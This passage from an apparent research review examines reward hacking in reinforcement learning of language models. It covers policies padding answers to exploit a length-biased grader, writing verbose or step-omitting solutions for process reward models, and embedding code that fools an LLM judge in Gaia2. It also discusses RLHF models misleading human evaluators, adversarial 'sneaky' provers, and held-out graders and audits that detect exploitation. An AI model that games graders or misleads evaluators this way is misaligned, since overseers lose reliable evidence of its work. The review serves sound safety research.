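The clearest failure on answers beyond the lengths a grader usually sees comes from an unusually simple grader. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a grader to distinguish expert demonstrations, written by GPT-5.1, from a policy's own answers. The grader reduced each answer to eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, the proportions of several topics, and length. It then applied logistic regression to these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate the probability that the answer was a demonstration. The policy's reward was the logarithm of that probability.

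The researchers fitted separate graders for adult and child readers, and both learned positive weights on length and its square. If the other seven numbers in the formula stay the same and the products are ignored, padding an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about 11 under the adult grader and 8 under the child grader.

When the researchers froze the grader, the average length of the policy's answers rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the experts' demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the grader scored a randomly chosen demonstration as more expert-like than a randomly chosen policy answer only 7.6 per cent of the time.

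An independent judge found that this training made the answers worse. The policy beat the original model in 79.0 per cent of decided comparisons before the training and 58.1 per cent after it. This fall is more convincing because judges often favour long answers, which would have helped the trained policy. With length removed from the grader, the policy reached 83.7 per cent even though the grader was still frozen, so length accounts for most of the decline.

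The grader's fixed preference for length combined here with a failure of extrapolation. It learned the preference from relatively short answers, then applied the same weights to answers nearly three times as long as the average demonstration. The preference could also do harm without so large a shift. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the original model instead, length and the grader's ranking did not diverge as sharply, but including length still lowered the win rate from 83.2 to 67.0 per cent.

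Only this case links a grader's failure to answers far longer than those it was fitted to, and its grader, a formula with eight inputs, is a poor stand-in for a reward model that reads the whole text. For such reward models, Singhal and colleagues establish only a fixed preference. To show a blind spot, a study would need to find that the grader's false-positive rate is low within the training range and rises beyond it, and that the policy's answers move beyond that range.

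## Can a policy learn to write reasoning its grader cannot follow?

A grader may be unable to check an answer that has too many steps, has steps that are too complicated, or leaves out something the grader needs to see. Each of these reduces the answer's legibility, which is how reliably a weaker reader or grader can check it. Training can favour less legible answers without directly rewarding confusion if wrong answers score higher when they are harder to check.

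### Long solutions with high step scores

The prompted judges that He and colleagues tested did worse on longer chains of reasoning, but no policy had trained against them. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a process reward model on mathematics problems. The reward was the product of the reward model's scores for each step, and a program separately checked the final answers.

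The process reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. In one evaluation, the policy's solutions had an average process reward of 0.51, but only 1.7 per cent of them were correct. The curves come from problems that were unusually hard for this policy, because the researchers had picked ones on which every sampled attempt failed after a first round of ordinary training. Correctness stayed near zero under every method they compared, including their own, so the flat curve alone is weak evidence of exploitation. The stronger evidence is the large rise in process reward without a matching gain in correctness.

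Among wrong solutions, those with high process rewards generally had more words and steps than those with low rewards. In the published example, a geometry problem, the policy restates the question and works through neatly numbered steps to a wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues describe the text as verbose and its reasoning as unclear.

Each step's score is at most 1, so adding a step cannot raise the product of the scores unless it improves the scores of other steps. Twenty steps that score 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. A long, wrong solution therefore received a high reward only if the grading model scored nearly every step close to 1. The policy may have learned to write steps that looked sound individually, but the experiment did not test whether the grading model judged steps less accurately in longer solutions.

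A second process reward model gave the same policy's solutions an average score of only 0.03. Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses the answer check whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and uses the step scores only when every answer is wrong. Its solutions averaged 0.20 on the training grader and 0.14 on the second one. The researchers conclude that its reasoning was better, but its answers were correct no more often (1.6 per cent), so the solutions' higher scores on the second grader may reflect only their style.

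The harm was clearer in training on a full set of problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 14.2 per cent on a standard mathematics test with the product reward and 39.8 per cent with the answer check alone. Restricting the product reward to groups with no correct answer brought the score back to 39.6 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the product reward lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

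VeriGate may have its own length bias. As in *DeepSeekMath*, each step's credit includes the scores of all later steps, but VeriGate normalises the sums instead of the individual scores. If the scores are positive, each extra step increases the sum. The first of ten steps that score 0.5 each has a sum of 5, while the first of five steps that score 0.9 each has a sum of 4.5.

### Code that a judge accepted as an answer

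*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the policy made its answers too complicated instead of too long. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, using apps such as email and a calendar. The grader checks every action that changes something against a reference action. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, and a language model judges free text such as the content of a message.

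When the researchers used this grader as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the search tasks, where the grader checks only the final message to the user, by putting increasingly complex code into that message. One task asked which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. The policy's message announced a result but had nested conditional statements where the name should have been. The grader accepted the message even though the user could learn nothing from it.

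Froger and colleagues explain that the code overwhelmed the judge and produced false positives. They added the same check on message style to every task and report that it stopped the exploitation. They do not give the wording of the check or the judge's false-positive rate before or after adding it.

The judge could have rejected the message for not containing a name, without working out what the code did. A rule that rejects anything the judge cannot follow rejects few correct answers when the right answer is a short fact. It would reject more when the task calls for a proof or program, because a correct one can also be hard to follow.

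An ordinary test of the grader could easily have missed this weakness. In a set of 450 hand-labelled runs, 99 per cent of those the published grader accepted were correct. But the runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, and nothing suggests that any of these models had trained against the grader.

### Missing steps are the hardest errors to notice

Leaving out a faulty step can also raise a score. Suppose a process reward model scores three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the solution's score is their product, 0.16. If the policy leaves out the middle step, the product rises to 0.81, unless the model gives the next step a lower score because of the gap.

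Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people and models notice such gaps. GPT-4V wrote sound explanations of a verdict for 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. The researchers edited some of these explanations to omit an important premise, add a contradiction or include an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six models that can read images did a similar task.

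| Explanation | People who reported an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while a contradiction raised it by 54. Across all the explanations, people reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5 per cent) than when it was neutral (47.0 per cent).

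Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Telling a model judge what to look for therefore helps a great deal. The judge found 31 per cent of the omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79 per cent when the prompt listed the possible kinds of error. It wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound explanations with either prompt. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which prompt produced the ranges in the table, so those ranges are a weak guide to what models can do.

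The prompt aimed at omissions raised the most false alarms, but it might still be the best for training. If flagged answers get no reward, sound answers would be rewarded five times as often as incomplete ones under this prompt (50 against 10 per cent), compared with 3.8 times under the list of errors and 1.2 times under the general prompt (80 against 69 per cent). This assumes the rates stay the same during training, which the study did not test. The study used edited explanations of moral judgements, not a trained policy's output, and some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating.

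Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train models to mislead people even when nobody intends it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems from models before and after RLHF. After training, the answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote less readable programs.

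### How a prover-verifier game works

Developers can also try to train a policy to write solutions that a weaker grader can check. Before testing this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. A program checked the final answers, so the model had no learned grader to exploit, which shows that illegible reasoning is not by itself a sign of exploitation.

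They then set up a game between a small learned grader, the verifier, and a policy, the prover. The prover is a single model that plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the adversarial role, which the researchers call "sneaky", it should write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Each round has three steps:

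1. The researchers train the verifier, starting from its original weights, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They freeze the verifier and use reinforcement learning to train the prover in both roles, again from its original weights.
3. They stop when the adversarial prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

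The prover's reward depends on both the answer and the verifier's score. The researchers subtract the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem from each solution's score. Any solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its score if the answer suits the role, and minus its score if it does not. The invented scores below show the effect.

| Solution | Score above or below average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in adversarial role |
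|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution if the verifier gives it a low score. This encourages solutions that the verifier can check, but it can also discourage correct methods that are hard to explain.

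The theory behind the game requires two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond optimally. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the adversarial prover could switch to it and get a higher reward. The proof assumes provers can write any solution, and does not guarantee that training real networks leads to an equilibrium.

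Under these definitions, a solution is correct if its final answer is correct. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would have both properties even if it ignored the reasoning. To encourage clear reasoning, the verifier has to be too weak to solve the problems alone but strong enough to follow a good solution.

### What the game achieved

Training behaved much the same with verifiers that had between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent of the prover's pretraining compute, but with 0.01 per cent it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were illegible. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they cannot rule out badly chosen training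 settings as the cause.

Verifiers from later rounds were harder to exploit. The researchers tested this by training new adversarial provers, which shared no weights with the helpful one, on three different rewards. None of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 updates against verifiers from after the initial round that had 1 per cent of the prover's compute. Two of the attacks still worked against verifiers with 0.1 per cent until round four.

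People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the initial model's and correct much more often. The adversarial prover's errors became subtler, and in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, people had more trouble judging its solutions.

If the two provers write in different styles, the verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of finding errors. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round. With a different reward, which gave the same fixed penalty to every solution whose answer did not suit its prover's role, the styles stayed distinct and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to exploit.

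### The accuracy cost, and a separate translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60 per cent and the other model's at about 80 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that the prover used the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution, so it had to reason in a form that a much smaller model could follow. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using a second model to write the explanation.

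Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work as a solution that is easy to check. They call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if its reasoning differs. An adversarial translator sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one, while a verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

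When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation must also give the wrong answer. Kim and Lee therefore require the verifier to accept translations only when the answer is correct. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound in this narrower sense. In training, a faithful translation with an above-average score earns a positive reward if the solver was right and a negative one if it was wrong. This discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing.

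The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The results below are for 1,024 grade-school math test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Modified version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and its reward penalises any other, which makes this result less surprising. The comparison with the original game is also rough because Kim and Lee changed its reward, training algorithm and models. They note that their version could not reason privately before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy.

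They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. One of their examples shows how a shorter solution can leave out a step the reader needs. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The adversarial translation works out the same two numbers but answers 126. Because the written steps are almost identical, a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. A verifier that can add the numbers itself would not need that step to be written out.

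### Does legibility carry over?

Kirchner and colleagues found that training for a small verifier also helped people judge solutions, but making a verifier harder to exploit may not be enough to help them. In another version of the game, they removed the two roles, rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, and retrained the verifier between rounds. The prover generally took longer to exploit later verifiers, but people did not judge its solutions significantly more accurately. This was another pilot study with possible flaws, but it suggests that the separate roles may help make solutions legible to people.

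Graders do not always agree, either. Agrawal and colleagues' policy scored far higher on its training grader than on a second grader. But the policy was trained only to raise a score, without an adversary or a retrained grader, so the result does not show that legibility from a prover-verifier game would fail to transfer to other graders. A solution that passes one small verifier could still have gaps that another would detect.

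Harder tasks are a larger uncertainty because both prover-verifier studies used grade-school mathematics, where solutions follow standard patterns and every training problem has a known answer. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on one standard mathematics test but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions scored poorly. A policy trained against such a grader may avoid sound reasoning that the grader cannot follow. A clearer explanation will not help if a small verifier cannot follow a correct solution in any form. A larger verifier might follow it, but in the one test with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions became hard to read.

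## Can held-out graders reveal exploitation?

Developers use a held-out grader to evaluate a policy but never to reward it, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting that grader's mistakes. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the held-out grader's scores stall or fall, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training grader. But this comparison requires extra grading, and it works only if the two graders make different mistakes.

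### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, avoid this expense by detecting exploitation from the data that training already produces. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters and probabilities at every point. The record leaves out only information about correctness beyond the training grader's verdicts.

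Two training runs could have the same starting policy, prompts, grader and random choices, but in one every answer the grader accepts is correct, and in the other some accepted answers are wrong. In both runs, the policy writes the same first batch of answers, gets the same verdicts and receives the same update, and this repeats until training ends. The training records are therefore identical, so an alarm based only on them that goes off when some accepted answers are wrong must also go off when all of them are correct. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

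Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot tell from the record which ones they are. Swapping the true labels "correct" and "wrong" across all accepted answers would leave the record unchanged, so a monitor's judgment of any accepted answer is wrong under one of the two labellings. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. This limit applies to KL penalties and any other penalty that depends only on the policy and the training grader's scores.

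The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task if it uses outside knowledge. A person reading a log full of stray punctuation knows that punctuation does not solve mathematics problems, and the log-reading agent in the CHERRL experiments could use similar knowledge. Such knowledge helps less with a 3,000-word proof that neither a person nor an agent can check.

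### When accepted errors take over

The share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, can rise or fall unseen during training. Moya and colleagues derive the exact condition. Let c, e and r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that kind of answer more likely as fast as possible. Then q grows whenever

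(e − c) · (c − r) + q × |e − c|² > 0

The product (e − c) · (c − r) is the effect described earlier, in which learning correct answers also favours accepted errors, or suppresses them if the product is negative. The other term is the effect of accepted errors reinforcing themselves.

The researchers tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. At the start, the product was −1 and |e − c|² was 4, so q would grow if it was above 25 per cent. The grader initially accepted two-thirds of the answers. When 10 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, the share of correct answers rose throughout training. When 30 per cent were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 50 per cent were wrong, it fell from the start. The grader's acceptance rate rose in all three cases.

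The rejected answers also affected the outcome. The researchers started with 30 per cent of accepted answers wrong and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness rose throughout when the product was −3, but began to fall after a brief rise when it was +1. Two runs can therefore start with the same acceptance rate and the same share of errors and still have opposite outcomes.

### Correcting the policy with audits

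An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely, and push the parameters the other way. If they audit a random quarter of the accepted answers, they count each error they find four times. The estimate is still right on average, but noisier than if they audited every accepted answer.

This correction may also make correct answers less likely, because the policy uses the same parameters to produce them and errors. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, a step called projection. Their analysis assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, so the acceptance rate is the rate of correct answers plus the rate of accepted errors. If the correction leaves this total unchanged, any reduction in accepted errors becomes an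 equal gain in correct answers. The argument fails if the grader rejects some correct answers, because those rejected answers could become rarer at the same time.

They tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, for example, 112212 becomes 121221211221. A program rewarded any answer in the right format whose last two digits were correct. The prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair and wrong digits before it, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the program rejected.

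The table gives average results on test prompts after 20 rounds of training, over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
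| GRPO with unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

GRPO alone looks as successful as the corrected runs by acceptance rate. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0 per cent with projection and 65.6 per cent without it, but projection made no clear difference by the end.

Auditing every accepted answer provides the true label of every answer that training rewards, so its success is unsurprising. The result with a quarter of the audits, about 72 per run, is more informative. But the audit labels were perfect, and copying a hint is a single behaviour that a few audits can expose. Audits of long arguments would take more work and contain mistakes, which the policy could then learn through the correction. Once an auditor's labels are used in training, the auditor is no longer a held-out grader, so developers need another check to evaluate the trained policy.

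### Three judges and two training graders

No program can supply true labels for most open-ended questions, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three language models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded answers using the same rubrics and instructions as the training grader but took no part in training. A gap between the proxy reward and the panel's score therefore comes from the graders, not the rubrics.

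The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical or scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. On the starting policy's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong grader agreed on 92 per cent of each.

With the weak grader, the panel's score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The proxy reward kept rising almost to the end. With the strong grader, the proxy reward and the panel's score stayed close. The proxy and gold scores in the *Rubric Dropout* run separated much as they did with the weak grader.

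HealthBench, an outside test, showed a similar pattern. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The starting policy scored 21.4 per cent. The policy trained with the weak grader reached 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

### Measuring exploitation one criterion at a time

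A gap between two average scores does not show what the policy is learning at a given moment. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at criteria that the training grader had newly credited, meaning that it marked them as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

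Suppose the training grader newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three judges reject only the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is then 3 out of 10 points, or 30 per cent. If any judge accepts that criterion, the rate is zero.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

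Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak medical grader, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave them higher scores overall.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend, because random grading errors can make it high even if the policy learns nothing. Suppose the policy's answers stay the same between two checkpoints and meet 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria, and the grader makes random errors on 5 per cent of criteria each time. At the second checkpoint, the grader newly credits about 3.3 criteria that the answers do not meet and 1.4 that they do, so the exploitation rate is 70 per cent if the panel is always right. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent under the strong grader could be such noise.

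The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements, so false credits make up a larger share of the new credits. This cannot fully explain the rise with the weak grader, because its proxy reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The policy must have been collecting more credit that the panel did not accept.

### What the graders wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues examined all 53,447 cases in which a training grader gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below are invented.

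| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The rubric asks for three side effects and the answer gives two |
| Credit for something the answer never states | 34.6% | The rubric asks for a warning about alcohol and the answer mentions only the liver |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | The rubric asks for the children's dose and the answer discusses dosing in general |

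The weak grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and changed little during training. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges, so its descriptions are based on the assumption that the panel was right.

Answers grew longer in all four runs. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Scientific answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. Answers grew more in the runs with more exploitation, but the mix of mistakes stayed stable. This suggests that the policy was exploiting existing weaknesses more often, since a new kind of failure beyond a certain length would probably have changed the mix. The study did not measure false-positive rates by length, and it limited answers to 2,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about how graders handle very long answers.

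### Better by the rubric, worse overall

A panel that uses the training rubric can find the training grader's mistakes in applying it, but not faults in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also had the three judges compare answers without the rubric. They did this for the medical policy that was trained with the strong grader and had shown little sign of exploitation.

The judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's on 78.4 per cent without it. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

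| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those for correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the policy's success on the presence criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its success on the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the cause by training with a rebalanced rubric.

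The judges had no rubric, but their prompt still affected the result. It asked them to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, and it told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A reader who values completeness more might choose differently, and the researchers did not have people compare the same answers. The preference also depended on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

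A stronger training grader reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Using three frontier models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no grader at all. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then compute how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

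gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the policy is given the rubric when it samples the answers. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

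Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, at most 100 steps apart, while the proxy reward peaked at or near the end. For the two larger policies, the gap and the panel's score also peaked at nearly the same time.

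Length does not explain the signal. Answers grew the most in the runs with the weak grader, yet those were the runs where the gap stalled or reversed. If longer answers had been enough to close the gap, it should have closed most steadily there.

Stopping at the gap's peak would have helped only a little. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three policies trained with the weak medical grader lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of the panel's score when stopped at the peak of the proxy reward, and at most 0.13 points when stopped at the gap's peak.

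This success is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues. Although the policy's parameters and probabilities are part of the training record, the gap also depends on the assumption that the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. If those answers were wrong and the training grader accepted them, the gap could close in exactly the same way while the policy got worse. The proof shows that no method can rule this out from the record alone.

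Mahmoud and colleagues used their held-out panel to check the assumption that the policy could satisfy the rubric when shown it. In the two runs with the weak grader, answers written with the rubric in view scored between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout training. Answers written without it never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The gap worked as a signal in these runs because the assumption held, but it could mislead on problems too hard for the policy even with the rubric.

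Any fault in the rubric also affects the gap. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the starting policy in medicine.

### Does agreement with a reference predict good training?

If strong graders are harder to exploit, developers might choose the training grader that agrees best with a trusted reference. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using 12 training graders on medical, financial and legal tasks. Their references, which they call golden verifiers, were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They measured each grader's agreement with the references on a fixed set of answers, then used the references to score the policies trained with each grader.

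A grader's agreement with the references was a useful but unreliable guide to how well a policy trained with it would score. On the hard medical tasks, the grader LFM2 24B had an F1 score of 0.54 and produced weak policies. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had F1 scores of about 0.76, but an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best, scoring 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen ended below its starting score. A larger Gemma model had an F1 score of 0.83, but its policy also scored 0.34. On the full set of medical tasks, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did, yet its policy scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's.

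One likely reason is that F1 counts every criterion equally, while the training reward weights them. A mistake that raises every answer's score equally also lowers F1 but does not affect GRPO. The fixed answers came from an untrained model, so the agreement scores do not cover what the policy wrote later. Chance may also have contributed, since each agreement score came from only 20 or 40 tasks and the researchers did not repeat the training runs under controlled conditions.

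Plesner and colleagues found that very weak graders can harm training, and the cheap graders that worked well were often fairly accurate, so their results do not show that weak graders are safe. Marking 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, but most of that difference came from the price per token. Their 12 graders did not include GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

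The study of cheap graders by Plesner and colleagues also could not reveal every kind of exploitation. It observed changes in answer length but did not test specifically for exploitable biases. Its reference graders used the rubrics, so they would miss the kind of decline that judges without a rubric found. Training also limited answers to 5,000 tokens. A grader flaw that appears only in longer answers could not have affected the policies, and a policy that wrote past the limit might have lost marks for unfinished answers.

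The benchmarks developers use to choose reward models have the same problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained against those reward models. They recommend making the better and worse answers in a test as similar as possible apart from correctness, so that a reward model cannot pass by, for instance, preferring longer answers. They also recommend comparing many good and bad answers to each prompt, taken from many models, because a policy in training writes a wide variety of answers.

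Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimisation. Benchmarks whose scores tracked the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some other measures of the trained policy's performance.

### When the held-out graders share the mistake

A held-out panel cannot reveal an exploit that also works on the panel. If three judges each accept a certain kind of wrong answer 20 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same shortcut, they may all accept it 20 per cent of the time, and adding judges that share the shortcut does not help.

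Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passed and failed criteria.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
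| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel's judges did. When the grader and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be wrong, and some of the 15 to 28 per cent exploitation under the strong grader may be the panel's mistakes. The weak grader did worse by the experts' standard as well as the panel's, so the evidence that a policy exploited it is more secure.

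In a separate test, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. The judges therefore seem to agree with one another more than with the experts, though the tests used different measures and different answers. Some of the disagreement with the experts may also reflect disagreement among people, since human markers typically score around 80 when compared with each other. The experts judged answers by older GPT-4 models, not by a policy trained to earn reward from a grader.

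The exploitation rate counts a case only when all three judges reject the criterion, so it misses any exploit that fools even one of them. One judge, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, as do both training graders. If it shares a weakness with those graders, the resulting exploits would not count. For this reason, Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

Plesner and colleagues had two human experts review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, and the experts found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, and the mistakes could all favour one kind of answer.

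The training grader and the panel are likely to make the same mistakes on over-long answers, because a solution with too many steps for the training grader to check may also have too many for the panel. Agreement on ordinary answers does not test this. Developers would first need to give the panel long solutions with known errors and measure how many it finds.

### When evaluation turns into selection

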